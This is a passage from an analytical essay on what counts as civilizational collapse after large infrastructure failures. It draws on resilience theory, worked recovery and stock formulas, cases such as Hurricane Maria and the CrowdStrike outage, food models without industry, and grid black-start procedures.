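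Kemp expects a modern collapse to be far worse than earlier ones rather than a liberation, partly because states now have nuclear weapons and partly because most people have specialized jobs and depend on global infrastructure. When earlier empires fell, people could often go back to farming or foraging.

### What carries over to a modern infrastructure failure

The dependence Kemp describes is the largest difference between the historical cases and a modern outage. Most people in pre-industrial societies were farmers, and those who grew their own grain could still eat if the government fell. Today roughly a quarter of the world's workers are in agriculture, and only a few percent in the richest countries. Many of their farms also need diesel, fertilizer and electric pumps. People in fifth-century Gaul had decades to adjust, whereas a city that loses power loses its lifts and card payments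 at once and may lose its water within hours.

Some early societies did depend on large shared works, and they are the closer comparison. Farming in the plains of Mesopotamia, in modern Iraq, relied on a network of canals too large for one village to maintain. Tainter describes how the network decayed under the later caliphs. By the early tenth century, nearly all the remaining irrigation weirs were close to Baghdad, and in many formerly prosperous districts tax revenue had fallen by at least 90 per cent within one lifetime. By the eleventh or twelfth century, people occupied only about 6 per cent of the area occupied 500 years earlier, and the population was at its lowest in five thousand years. The decay of the canals was not the only cause, since rebellion and falling revenue were part of the same decline, but the farmers there had much less to fall back on than those of Gaul.

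Tainter requires a collapse to happen within a few decades, and Cumming and Peterson within 25 years, to exclude slow declines. A blackout meets any such limit within hours, so its speed is no evidence that it amounts to a collapse. The losses also have to last. Diamond requires them to last for an extended time, and Cumming and Peterson for a generation, so a blackout that ends after a month meets neither condition.

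A blackout doesn't immediately reduce complexity either. Tainter, in a passage reprinted in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Collapse*, describes the structure that provides services to the population as losing capability or disappearing entirely. A national grid failure takes away much of that capability within hours, but the ministries, courts, companies and trained engineers still exist the next morning. Complexity in Tainter's sense starts to fall if the outage lasts so long that engineers leave their posts to look for food, or regions stop taking orders from the capital. UBC's *What is societal collapse and why does it matter?* defines collapse as the loss of a society's collective capacity to meet the basic needs of most of its people, so the harm from a blackout would count toward collapse sooner under that definition.

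Tainter argues that a single country is now unlikely to collapse on its own, because a neighbour would take it over or other governments would pay to keep it going. In his view, a new collapse would have to involve all complex societies together. If a grid failure were confined to one country, other countries would therefore have both the means and a motive to intervene.

Tainter's economic mechanism does not apply directly to blackouts, because people give up complexity when maintaining it is no longer worth it to them, and electricity is worth far more than it costs. But if an outage lasts so long that factories close and customers run out of money, a power company can't pay for new transformers, and a government without tax revenue can't either. The equipment failure would then have become the kind of collapse Tainter describes, and the grid could stay down even though engineers still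 knew how to repair it.

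## What resilience engineering counts as recovery

Engineers who study earthquakes, storms and blackouts have had more reason than historians to measure recovery, because most of the failures they deal with end in repair. Their best-known measure comes from *A Framework to Quantitatively Assess and Enhance the Seismic Resilience of Communities* (Bruneau, Chang and colleagues, 2003), which plots the quality of a community's infrastructure against time. The curve stays at 100 per cent until an earthquake strikes, then drops and climbs back as crews repair the damage.

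### The performance curve

The loss is the area between the curve and the 100 per cent line:

R = ∫ [100 − Q(t)] dt, from t = t₀ to t = t₁

Here Q(t) is the service level at time t, as a percentage of normal. The earthquake strikes at t₀, and service is fully restored at t₁. R is the loss of resilience. If a water network falls to 50 per cent and climbs steadily back over ten days, the area is a triangle and R is ½ × 50 × 10 = 250 percentage-point-days.

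Planners can use the formula to compare measures that otherwise have little in common. Stronger substations make the drop shallower and extra repair crews make the climb faster, and both reduce R.

Curves with different shapes can give the same total, however. A total outage of one day loses 100 × 1 = 100 percentage-point-days, and a 10 per cent shortfall lasting ten days loses 10 × 10 = 100 as well. A hospital with 12 hours of generator fuel might manage ten days of mild rationing but not the one-day blackout. The longer event could also be worse, if the shortfall means that one household in ten has no electricity at all for ten days. Those households will lose their food and perhaps their medicine, whereas nearly everyone could have coped with a day. Q(t) is an average over customers, so it does not distinguish this case from a 10 per cent cut shared equally by everyone.

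The formula has a more serious problem when service falls to 40 per cent and stays there. The loss grows by 60 points every day, reaching 1,800 after 30 days and 21,900 after a year. Because t₁ never arrives, the total is not finite, and an analyst who wants a finite figure has to choose a date to stop counting. That choice can change which of two systems ranks as more resilient. A system that fails completely for 20 days and then recovers fully loses 2,000 points. That is worse than the 1,800 the permanently degraded system loses over 30 days, but better than the 2,040 it loses over 34.

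The measure is good for ranking outages from which people recover, but it can't identify a permanent failure while the outage is under way. An infinite loss is arguably the right score for a permanent failure, and it does separate that failure from a recoverable one, but only for someone who already knows the whole future course of Q(t). During an outage, an analyst has to assume either that service will return or that it won't before calculating anything.

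### One stable state or several

The ecologist C. S. Holling identified the assumption behind the earthquake researchers' curve several years before they drew it. *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (Holling, 1996) separates two properties that are often both called resilience. Engineering resilience is how well a system resists disturbance and how fast it returns to its one steady state. Ecological resilience is how much disturbance a system can absorb before it changes into a different kind of system, controlled by different processes.

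Holling illustrated the difference with a ball on a landscape. If the landscape has a single valley, the ball always rolls back to the bottom, and pushes differ only in how far they move it and how soon it returns. If there is a second valley over the ridge, a hard enough push will leave the ball there. Ecological resilience is how hard that push must be. Holling pointed out that anyone who assumes a single stable state can only measure behaviour near it, such as return time. The loss integral is this type of measure because it combines the depth of a drop with the time to recover.

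The two properties can move in opposite directions. In the 1950s and 1960s, foresters in eastern Canada sprayed insecticide against the spruce budworm, a caterpillar that kills fir trees. The spraying kept trees alive and protected the pulp and paper industry, which built more mills. It also left large, uniform areas of forest with moderate infestations, which made possible a bigger outbreak than anyone had seen. A power company could face a similar problem if it stored all its spare parts in one depot for efficiency. Its crews might repair storm damage in a day when a rival with several scattered depots takes three. The company would then rank first on performance curves from past storms, even though a single flood could destroy its only depot.

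Holling concluded that reducing variation in living systems "inevitably" reduces resilience in the part under control. He compared the ranges of internal body temperature that animals can survive, which he found to be about 40 degrees Celsius for land animals that do not regulate their heat, 30 for aquatic ones and 20 for birds and mammals, which regulate it closely. Three groups of animals are weak evidence that the trade-off is inevitable, and Holling himself noted that birds and mammals flourish. Tight control does not mean that an engineered system is about to collapse, either. Grid operators hold the frequency of the current within a fraction of a hertz, and generators disconnect if it strays by a few hertz, yet grids have worked this way for generations.

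### Regime shifts and hysteresis

Ecologists call a move from one self-sustaining state to another a regime shift. In *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* (2001), Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues reviewed studies of lakes, coral reefs, oceans, forests and arid lands and found that gradual change in conditions can lead to a sudden switch. Many kinds of event can trigger the switch, but a loss of resilience usually comes first.

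Some regime shifts also show hysteresis, which means that restoring the old conditions does not restore the old state. Shallow lakes are the standard example. In a clear lake, water plants hold down the sediment and help keep the water clear, which gives them the light they need. Fertilizer and sewage feed algae, and past a certain level of nutrients the algae cloud the water, the plants die and the mud stirs up more easily. Suppose this happens at 100 units of nutrients. Cutting them back to 90 will not clear the lake, because the plants that kept it clear at 90 are gone. The nutrients may have to fall to 50 before the plants can return. Between 50 and 100, the lake can be clear or murky, depending on its history.

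A change that shows hysteresis can still be reversed. Scheffer (2001) reported in *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes* that temporarily removing some of the fish can often switch a murky lake back to clear. Many of these fish eat the tiny animals that graze on algae, so with fewer fish the algae decline and the plants get light again. Restoring the old state may require pushing a system well beyond its former conditions or changing a different part of it, and the loss is irreversible only if neither is feasible.

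Better evidence for a second stable state comes from cases in which people removed the original pressure and waited. Holling had collected several in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (1973). Overfishing caused Lake Erie's herring stock to crash in the early 1920s, before pollution had badly damaged the lake, and the stock did not recover when fishing eased. At Windermere in England, an experiment begun in 1939 trapped large numbers of perch. Nobody had removed perch from the lake's northern basin since 1947, but the population there still showed no tendency to return to its earlier size. On dry grazing land in the western United States, a researcher varied the number of cattle for 17 years. Once trees and shrubs had grown dense enough to take most of the moisture, the grass did not come back even without cattle, unless someone cleared the trees.

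A system that is recovering slowly can look almost unchanged for years. Lakes where towns diverted their sewage elsewhere improved slowly because nutrients had built up in the sediment. Walker and Meyers (2004) compiled a database of ecological thresholds largely to separate systems with two or more stable states from those with only one. Waiting can work for a system with one stable state, but a system that has settled into an alternative one needs further intervention.

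Social systems may have alternative states too. *Ecological resilience* (2016), a summary published by the US Geological Survey, gives the example of a thriving city that shifts into a poverty trap. An infrastructure failure could cause such a shift. In a simple model, a water company has fixed costs of $800,000 a year and 10,000 customers who each pay $100, so it needs at least 8,000 of them to break even. After a long outage, 4,000 households move away and income falls to $600,000. The company cuts maintenance, the service gets worse and more people leave. Repairing the pipe that caused the outage does not reverse the decline. Someone would have to cover the shortfall until at least 2,000 households came back.

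New Orleans went through part of this sequence. Within a month of Hurricane Katrina in August 2005, the city's electricity company, Entergy New Orleans, filed for bankruptcy because it had large repair bills and had lost most of its customers' payments. The company survived and crews restored the services, but the city's census population fell from about 485,000 in 2000 to 344,000 in 2010, and was still only 384,000 in 2020. This is weaker evidence than the grazing experiment, because the city had been losing people since the 1960s and the flood destroyed homes as well as services. The population might have stayed lower even without any such trap.

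Holling admitted that his examples were a biased sample and that some badly disturbed ecosystems had recovered fully. Most of those were open systems, in which plants or animals from elsewhere recolonized the damaged area. The nearest equivalent for damaged infrastructure is outside help, which can determine whether it recovers at all. Baum uses resilience to define global catastrophe, but global civilization cannot get outside help because there is no second civilization to provide it.

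### Four meanings of resilience

Engineers do not all mean the same thing by resilience. David Woods, a systems engineer at Ohio State University, sorted the uses of the word into four groups. Woods (2015), in *Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future of resilience engineering*, listed them as follows:

- **Rebound** is recovery from a trauma and return to equilibrium. Repair crews who reconnect a town after a storm provide it.
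- **Robustness** is the ability to absorb disturbances without losing function, as when a flood wall keeps a substation dry.
- **Graceful extensibility** is the opposite of brittleness. A system has it if people can stretch its capacity when a surprise takes it past its limits. A hospital that opens extra wards and calls in off-duty nurses is stretching in this way.
- **Sustained adaptability** belongs to networks whose design lets people keep adapting to new surprises as conditions change, perhaps over decades.

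Only rebound is directly about recovery. Robustness and graceful extensibility affect how much service people lose, and they appear on the performance curve as a shallower or more gradual drop. Sustained adaptability does not require a return to any earlier state, and it would hardly show on the curve for a single disaster. But it could matter a great deal after a very large failure, when people may have to find a new way to supply electricity or water because the old one is beyond repair.

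Energy Academic Group's *Practical Applications of Woods' Four Resilience Concepts* applies the list to military systems and describes rebound as a return to "previous function". This is a stricter standard than survival, and a planner who adopts it may spend money differently from one who wants a base to keep running in some form. The four kinds of resilience can also conflict. Burying a power cable protects it from wind, but if it fails, crews have to locate the fault and dig down to it, which slows rebound.

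Woods (2018), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, explains that resilience engineering uses "resilience" to mean a capacity to adapt that lets systems continue to function when challenged. Despite its name, the field is not mainly the study of recovery. Evidence that a grid is resilient in the field's sense is a reason to expect fewer or milder failures, but it is much weaker evidence that people could rebuild the grid after it stopped working altogether.

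### The choice of recovery target

Judging whether a system has recovered requires a target, which might be the old level of service, the minimum functions that people need, or a different arrangement that works. *Resilience definitions*, from New Zealand's Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment, covers both "bouncing back" to the earlier position and "bouncing forward" through learning and adaptation. The ministry also asks how much a system can reorganize before it no longer counts as having absorbed the shock.

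*Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) takes a fairly demanding definition of resilience from Walker and co-authors. A resilient system can reorganize, but it must keep "essentially the same function, structure, identity, and feedbacks". A system may keep some of these without the others, as when people preserve a function by replacing the structure that used to provide it.

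A hypothetical town gets all its electricity from a distant central grid. The grid fails and its owner decides not to rebuild the line. Over 18 months, the residents install solar panels, batteries and a small hydroelectric plant, which together provide 60 per cent of the previous supply. By day 40, they have enough for the water pumps, the clinic, the telephones and food refrigeration, which together need 25 per cent of the previous supply.

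Judged by the old service level, the town never recovers. Its loss integral grows by 40 points a day, and after ten years it equals the loss from a four-year total blackout. Equating the two is absurd, because people can live in the town now but could not have stayed through the blackout without bringing in supplies. One problem is that Q(t) measures the amount of electricity. Residents who have switched to efficient lamps and refrigerators may get most of their former light and cooling from much less power. The other problem is that the calculation treats a full return to the past service level as the only acceptable end point.

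If the target is minimum functions, the town recovered on day 40. This is the most useful target for emergency planners, who have to know when people will stop dying for lack of water or medical care. But it is too weak a test of full recovery, because a town could meet it and stay at the minimum for fifty years. The town's cannery may have closed because it cannot run on the new supply, and a quarter of the workforce may have gone with it.

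The third target depends on whether the new arrangement works, and for how long. The town has lost its old structure, since many small generators have replaced the large grid, but it has kept the function of supplying electricity. It may also have gained ecological resilience, because no single broken line can black out every street. Arnscheidt and colleagues note that a large system sometimes keeps its identity only because smaller systems within it change radically. The country around this town is still an electrified industrial society, and letting the town change may have cost the country less than rebuilding the line.

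This target fits the question of civilizational collapse best, provided that "works" includes being able to keep the arrangement going. A society that rebuilt its electricity supply on different principles would not have collapsed merely because its old grid was gone. But the town's batteries will wear out, probably within 10 to 20 years, and the residents, who cannot make new ones, will buy them from factories that run on other people's grids. If every central grid had failed at once, the panels and batteries would have powered the town for some years, and after that its recovery would depend on whether anyone could still make replacements.

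## Breadth and duration: how wide and how long

People get through an outage partly because other places still have power, such as the factories that supply the solar town's batteries. A wider failure therefore makes recovery harder, as well as harming more people.

Breadth can mean the area that loses service, the number of people living there, or the number of sectors that are down, where a sector is one kind of infrastructure, such as water or payments. These measures often diverge. An ice storm in northern Canada can cut power to a huge area where very few people live, while a fault in Tokyo can affect many people in a small area. If satellite navigation failed everywhere, it would affect every country, but the water supply would keep running.

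Each measure roughly indicates what help is still available. Area affects how far crews and fuel have to travel. Population affects how many people can send food or money relative to how many need it. The number of sectors affects whether nearby help can get through. If only electricity fails, a power company can telephone a supplier, pay for a part and have a lorry bring it. If telephones, payments and diesel supplies fail too, the company may be unable to get the part even from a warehouse in the next town.

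Breadth matters for collapse mainly because of this loss of outside help. A broader outage also harms more people, which counts toward damage thresholds, but a hundred towns that each recover within a week have not collapsed, however large their combined losses.

In *The Largest Crop Production Shocks*, Jehn, Mulhall and colleagues (2026) found that every country had big drops in crop production between 1961 and 2023. A country's worst drop was typically about 30 per cent, most often because of drought, but world production rarely fell by more than 5 per cent. A country that loses 30 per cent of its crops can therefore usually find another with grain to sell. If every country lost 30 per cent in the same year, each would face a loss of familiar size, but none would have a surplus to sell. Even in ordinary years, poor countries may be unable to pay for imports, and exporters sometimes stop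 selling, as Russia did with wheat after its drought in 2010.

### Local collapse, a broken world and global collapse

Three philosophers, Daniel Steel, Tyler DesRoches and Kian Mintz-Woo, have set out a scale of collapse by breadth. They wrote about climate change, in an article for the journal *PNAS* that also appears as The Wire Science's *Climate Crisis*, but the scale would work for other hazards. They define civilization collapse as the loss of a society's capacity to maintain essential governance functions, especially security, the rule of law and the provision of necessities such as food and water. They then describe three scenarios:

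- **Local collapse.** Particular vulnerable places collapse, while civilization elsewhere largely adapts. The Syrian civil war is a suggested example. Model simulations indicate that climate change made the kind of drought that preceded it more than twice as likely, though political conflict and incompetent government may also have been crucial.
- **A broken world.** Many cities and some whole countries collapse. Some large cities and national governments remain, but with persistent shortages of food and water. The name comes from the philosopher Tim Mulgan.
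- **Global collapse.** People have virtually abandoned every large urban area, no functioning nation state is left, and the world's population has fallen significantly.

A broken world has more collapsed places than a local collapse, and the places still standing are in worse condition. After a local collapse, other countries can take in refugees and send grain. In a broken world, the surviving governments are short of food and water themselves. Steel and his co-authors describe global collapse as an extension of this state, in which further shocks cause the weakened survivors to collapse too. Each additional collapse would leave fewer places able to help the growing number in need.

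They acknowledge that accounts of how local collapses might spread are "inevitably somewhat speculative". In one scenario they discuss, food shortages lead governments to ban exports or go to war, which spreads the trouble to countries that had enough food. They also complain that writers on collapse rarely consider cases in which people adapted. For example, when land sank and the sea rose around cities, the inhabitants often built sea defences and stayed.

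The scale needs some adjustment for infrastructure failures, because Steel and his co-authors imagine a process that starts small and might take a century or more, whereas a worldwide grid failure would be broad on the first day. That early breadth would not make it a global collapse, because their definition concerns the capacity to provide food and water, which can survive an interruption in supply. A city whose taps run dry for two days still has the capacity to supply water if its engineers are about to restart the pumps. The definition does not specify how long the taps would have to stay dry before the city lost that capacity.

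In 2018, the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, a group of executives and local officials who advise the US president, published *Surviving a Catastrophic Power Outage*. The report defines a catastrophic power outage as an event beyond modern experience that exhausts or exceeds mutual aid. Such an outage would probably come with little or no warning, affect several states or regions and tens of millions of people, and last for weeks or months because of physical damage. It would also force other critical sectors, such as water, healthcare and finance, to run in a degraded state.

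Mutual aid is the system by which American utilities lend each other repair crews after storms. The most useful test in the definition is whether this aid is exhausted, because that depends on who is left to help. The same storm might exhaust the available crews in a year when another storm had already called some away, but not in other years. The figures for people and weeks are easier to check, but they don't show why an outage of that size would differ in kind from a smaller one.

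The council was writing about one country, so an outage could meet every part of its definition while Europe and Asia were untouched and able to help. Such an outage would fall well short of a civilizational collapse.

### When repair takes longer than stocks last

A good threshold for duration is the point where essential stocks run out before repairs are finished. People can live on what they have stored until then, but afterwards they have to go without, leave, or get supplies from somewhere else. A fixed number of days is a poor threshold because a week without electricity can be fatal in an intensive care ward and only a nuisance in a holiday cabin.

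Different stocks run out at different times. A city's tanks may hold about a day's treated water, a hospital may have generator fuel for a few days, and pharmacies may have medicines for a few weeks. Food stocks usually last longer. An outage can therefore pass the threshold for one service long before another, so a warning should specify which stock it refers to.

The time that a stock lasts also depends on how much people use and how much they can still produce:

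time until the stock runs out = S / (c − p)

Here S is the stock in months of normal use, and c and p are current use and current production as fractions of normal use. If a region has three months of food, people eat normally and farms produce nothing, the food lasts three months. If people eat 80 per cent of the normal amount and farms still produce 50 per cent of it, the food lasts 3 / (0.8 − 0.5) = 10 months. If production is at least as large as consumption, the food never runs out, however long the outage lasts.

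Wider damage makes repairs slower because it leaves fewer undamaged regions to help. Suppose a country has 100 equal regions, each with one repair crew. Each undamaged region can lend a tenth of its crew's time. A damaged region needs 10 crew-months of work, so its crew would take ten months without help.

If k regions are down, the other 100 − k can together lend 0.1 × (100 − k) crews. Shared equally, this gives each damaged region

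1 + 0.1 × (100 − k) / k = 0.9 + 10/k crews,

and the repair time in months is 10 divided by that number.

| Regions down | Crews in each damaged region | Months to repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 1.4 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 10 |

Suppose every region has three months of essential supplies and can't produce more during an outage. If four regions are down, the crews finish just in time, but if five are down, the supplies run out almost two weeks before the repairs end. The damage in each affected region is the same in both cases, and even with five down, 95 of the 100 regions are still working.

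The first few damaged regions add the most to the repair time. Going from one damaged region to five nearly quadruples it, whereas going from 20 to 100 adds less than three months, because by then each region is already doing most of its own repairs. The country could cope with 13 damaged regions if it had six months of supplies instead of three, and with all 100 if it had more than ten months.

The borrowed crews would also do more good if they were shared unequally. With five regions down, managers could send nearly all the help to four of them, which would be running again within the three months, while the fifth would take about 3.6 months. Only one region, rather than all five, would then run short for a few weeks, though its residents might not accept being last.

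The example is simpler than any real country because it assumes that crews travel instantly, every region needs the same work, and nobody runs out of spare parts. Repair crews also eat from the same stocks as everyone else, and if they leave to look for food after the threshold, the remaining work will take longer than the formula predicts.

### A very wide failure and a very long one

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that ran its software. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million of them crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations, and banks, broadcasters and emergency call centres around the world lost systems. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this did not fix computers that had already crashed, and staff had to restart many of them by hand. By 25 July, the company reported that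 more than 97 per cent of its Windows sensors were working again.

In area and number of sectors, this was one of the broadest infrastructure failures ever, but it was shallow, since fewer than 1 per cent of the world's Windows computers crashed. Essential stocks did not run out, and most organizations didn't need to borrow crews because their own staff could follow the published instructions. In the 100-region country, if each region needed only 0.2 crew-months of work instead of 10, repairs would take about six days even if every region were down and none had outside help. Breadth can push repairs past the threshold only when the damaged places could not finish in time on their own.

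Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017 and blacked out the whole island, which had about 3.3 million people. Crews took until August 2018, nearly eleven months, to reconnect almost all customers. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 more deaths than normal between the hurricane and the end of February 2018. That figure covers all the effects of the storm, so it does not show how many deaths the blackout caused.

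Many communities used up their own fuel, bottled water and medicines long before the power came back, and then survived largely on supplies from outside. Federal agencies shipped in food, water and generators, and crews from the mainland rebuilt power lines. Residents could also leave, and the island's population fell by about 4 per cent in the year to July 2018. The courts and the police kept working, though badly at first, so it is hard to call this even a local collapse.

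Help was slow to reach Puerto Rico, although most of the United States was undamaged. The island's power company was already bankrupt, and it at first hired a small Montana contractor instead of asking other utilities for mutual aid. Hurricanes Harvey and Irma had also kept many mainland crews busy that season. Help can therefore fail to come even when a disaster affects a small area. But people could correct the mistake here because there were still crews to send.

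### Feeding the world without industry

No modern infrastructure failure has been both worldwide and long, so the evidence on such a failure comes from models. The most detailed models concern food. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much the yields of corn, rice, soybeans and wheat would fall if the electricity grid failed everywhere and industry stopped. Those crops supply 57 per cent of the calories people eat.

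They divided the world's farmland into cells about 9 kilometres across at the equator. For each cell they collected data on yields, nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation, use of machinery, climate and soil. They then fitted a statistical model for each crop, in the form

ln(expected yield) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ

where each x is one of these factors and each β is the strength of its effect. Because the left side is a logarithm, losing an input multiplies the expected yield by a fixed amount. If losing irrigation left 60 per cent of a yield and losing machinery left 70 per cent, losing both would leave 0.6 × 0.7 = 42 per cent.

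In the first year of the scenario, electric irrigation pumps stop, but farmers still have tractor fuel, a small stock of pesticides, and leftover fertilizer equal to about 12 per cent of normal annual use. People slaughter most livestock for food and keep cattle to pull ploughs. From the second year there is no fuel, pesticide or artificial fertilizer, and the only added nitrogen comes from the manure of the working cattle.

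| Crop | Yield loss in the first year | Yield loss after that |
|---|---|---|
| Corn | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |

Losses are heaviest where farming is most industrial. From the second year, North America and Oceania lose almost 48 per cent and Europe loses 44 per cent, with parts of central Europe losing up to 75 per cent. Africa loses about 26 per cent in both phases. World production has rarely dropped by 5 per cent since 1961, so these are enormous shocks, and there is no unaffected continent to make up the difference.

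Moersdorf and colleagues think their estimates are probably too low. They had no suitable data on seeds, crop varieties or whether farmers know how to work without machines. Corn is a particular worry because most farmers buy hybrid seed from specialized companies. The model also produced higher rice yields when farmers used no pesticides, which is odd. More fundamentally, the model compares places that use many inputs today with places that use few. A farmer in Iowa who suddenly lost fuel and fertilizer might do worse than one who had always farmed without them, at least for the first few seasons.

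Falling yields would also reduce trade. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) applied the second-phase losses to 2022 international trade in the same crops. In the model, if a country's yield falls by 30 per cent, each of its exports falls by 30 per cent, and importers can't find new suppliers. Most countries lose between 25 and 50 per cent of their food imports. They mostly keep the same trading partners, because the losses are fairly even across the world.

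The comparison case is a nuclear war between India and Pakistan whose smoke blocks sunlight. Wheat yields fall by a similar amount in the median country, but most countries lose between 50 and 100 per cent of their food imports, mainly because the cold ruins harvests in large exporters such as Canada, Russia and the United States. Breadth therefore depends on which places fail as well as how many, since a failure that spared half the world could still cut off help if it hit the few countries that supply everyone else.

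The model's export rule probably overstates how much grain countries would keep exporting. Suppose a country grows 100 million tonnes of grain, uses 80 million and exports 20 million. After a 40 per cent loss, it has 60 million tonnes. In the model, it still exports 12 million, which leaves 48 million at home. A real government might well ban exports first. Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues also left out the wider effects of losing industry, which would presumably include disruption to ports and payments. On the other hand, much of the grain was feeding animals, and people could eat it instead.

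Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues (2016) used this last point in *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled* to make a much more hopeful argument, that people could grow enough food for everyone without industry. They estimated from old records of Japanese rice and American wheat that yields would fall by about 60 per cent, to pre-industrial levels, which is more pessimistic than Moersdorf's results. But they put the world's food production at about 3.8 billion tonnes a year in dry weight, and human consumption at only about 1.5 billion. Livestock, biofuels and waste account for most of the difference.

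Cole and colleagues calculated that farms would still supply 115 per cent of human needs if people stopped feeding edible crops to animals and halved the waste after harvest. Beans and other legumes would add nitrogen to the soil, and ash from burned wood would supply potassium. The world has plenty of cattle for ploughing, with one head for every 1.23 hectares of cultivated land, compared with one draft animal for every 7.4 hectares on a typical pre-industrial farm. Clearing all the world's forests for farmland could raise the supply to 380 per cent of needs, but Cole and colleagues regard this as a last resort.

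The two sets of results are compatible, because a loss of half the world's crops would be the worst food shock in modern history but might still leave enough to live on. In terms of the stock formula, Cole and colleagues claim that p could exceed c worldwide, so food stocks would only have to last through the changeover. They estimate those stocks at about four months, near the bottom of the four-to-seven-month range that Baum cites.

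A world average hides large regional shortages, however. Cole and colleagues calculated that farms without industry would supply 5,500 kilocalories per person per day in North America but only 1,800 in Africa and 1,300 in Europe. They considered moving 440 million people by sailing ship, mostly to North America, with 280 million coming from Europe and the rest from Africa. They estimated that Europe has about 6.9 months of stored food and Africa 1.7. If crops came in evenly through the year, those stocks would cover the shortfall for about 18 months in Europe and a year in Africa. Ships could instead carry grain to Europe and Africa. Feeding 280 million people takes roughly 60 million tonnes a year, around an eighth of the grain that countries now trade. Cole and colleagues thought that with other food sources, such as fish and crop residues, nobody would have to move to another continent.

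The European shortage may also be much smaller than they feared. Based on wheat yields, they assumed that European farms are seven times as productive as before industrialization, which implies a loss of about 86 per cent. Moersdorf and colleagues estimated a loss of 44 per cent, which would leave Europe with about four times as much food as in the earlier calculation, and a surplus instead of a shortage. Their estimate uses much better data on where crops grow but leaves out the problem of seeds, so the true loss could lie anywhere between the two figures.

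These studies are not independent. David Denkenberger is an author of all three, and few researchers work on the subject. The studies also don't test whether governments could organize the change. Cole and colleagues explicitly left economics and politics for later work, and Moersdorf and colleagues assumed that enough transport would keep running to deliver supplies to farms and food to people. Governments would have to ration grain and persuade farmers to give up their herds while the governments themselves were short of electricity and communications. If they failed, people could starve even though the world had enough food.

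Moersdorf and colleagues estimated that the fuel already above ground includes 147 million tonnes of diesel (in oil equivalent), while farms use 111 million tonnes of oil products a year. They assigned the diesel to farming, which would give farmers a year to make ploughs and train animals, and left the petrol for critical transport. But most heavy lorries and large backup generators also run on diesel. If lorries and generators took half of it, the rest would last farms about eight months, and in some places it would run out before the next harvest.

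## Restart capacity: whether stopped systems can be started again

Stored food and diesel give people time, but people can end an outage only if they can restart what has stopped. This can be hard even when nothing is broken. A coal-fired power station uses several per cent of its own electricity to run its pumps, fans and coal mills, so its staff can't start it if the grid has no power. Other systems depend on each other in a similar way, and two undamaged systems may both stay down because each needs the other to start first.

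### How engineers restart a dead grid

A few generators can start without any outside electricity. FERC, the federal energy regulator in the United States, calls them "blackstart" resources. Many are hydroelectric plants, where a battery can open the gates and falling water turns the turbine. Others are gas turbines with a small diesel engine to start them spinning. Black start, the procedure for reviving a whole grid from these generators, has four main steps:

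1. Operators open circuit breakers to divide up the dead network, so that the first generator won't have to supply a whole city. Staff then start the self-starting generators.
2. Operators energize a line from each of these to a larger power station, whose staff use the electricity to run pumps and fans until the station can supply itself.
3. They reconnect customers in small blocks, while the power stations raise their output to match.
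4. The result is several small working grids, which engineers call islands. To join two islands, operators bring them to the same frequency and voltage, wait until their alternating currents rise and fall together, and close the breaker between them.

The third step has to be done slowly because generation must match consumption from moment to moment. If operators connect too many customers at once, the generators slow down, the frequency falls, and protective equipment disconnects the generators, so the island goes dark again. Homes also draw more power than usual just after an outage because all the refrigerators and heaters start together.

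A common rule of thumb limits each block of reconnected demand to about 5 per cent of the generating capacity already running. An island with 100 megawatts running could therefore add 5 megawatts, enough for a few thousand homes. If operators start new generators at the same pace, running capacity doubles after about 14 blocks, because 1.05¹⁴ ≈ 2. Going from 100 to 200 megawatts takes as many blocks as going from 10,000 to 20,000, so most customers get their power back late in the process.

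### Equipment, people and authority

Other systems have their own versions of black start. Their operators need working equipment, spare parts, fuel, people who know the procedure, a way for those people to talk to each other, and someone with the authority to decide. A shortage of any one of these can prevent a restart, even if the others are plentiful.

Some spare parts take a long time to get. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) puts the wait for a custom-built large transformer at months and sometimes years. In 2013, gunfire at a Californian substation disabled 17 transformers, and the repairs and improvements took about a month and cost roughly $100 million. The substation's owner could hire contractors and buy parts because the rest of the country was working normally.

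A shortage of workers could do as much harm as a shortage of parts. Denkenberger and colleagues describe a scenario in which a severe pandemic keeps electricity workers at home and storm damage goes unrepaired for several weeks. Electricity supply and demand eventually become so unbalanced that power stations shut down automatically, and too few staff are left to restart them. Telephones, water supply and fuel extraction then fail, which stops deliveries of the spare parts that the grid needs. The scenario is a qualitative illustration, not a forecast. Denkenberger and colleagues suggest that soldiers could fill some of the empty posts, though they would need either training before the pandemic or experienced operators to direct them.

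Denkenberger and colleagues also propose a backup shortwave radio network. In a large outage, its operators could find out whether the failure was local, regional or global, and tell people which prearranged plan to follow. Without that information, a town might wait for help from a neighbour that had also lost power.

A restart requires someone with the authority to choose which district gets electricity first and to let repair crews into locked sites. They may also have to release fuel to people who can't pay for it until the banks reopen. This authority is easy to overlook because it takes almost no resources in normal times.

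### A test for circular dependence

These requirements can form a circle. For example, a power station needs fuel, the fuel depot needs electricity for its pumps, and neither can start first. Planners can look for such circles with a simple procedure:

1. Write down what each stopped system needs in order to start.
2. List everything that can run without help from any stopped system.
3. Add every system whose requirements are all on the list.
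4. Repeat step 3 until a pass adds nothing.

Any system that never joins the list needs outside help. In symbols, if Lₙ is the list after n passes, the next list is

Lₙ₊₁ = Lₙ ∪ {s : every requirement of s is in Lₙ}

Every pass except the last adds at least one system, so the procedure always ends. The order in which planners consider the systems doesn't affect the final list, because adding one system never removes something that another needs.

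Take an invented economy with four systems, all stopped and all undamaged.

| System | What it needs in order to start |
|---|---|
| Grid power | Electricity, voice contact, fuel delivery |
| Communications | Electricity, voice contact |
| Payments | Electricity, communications |
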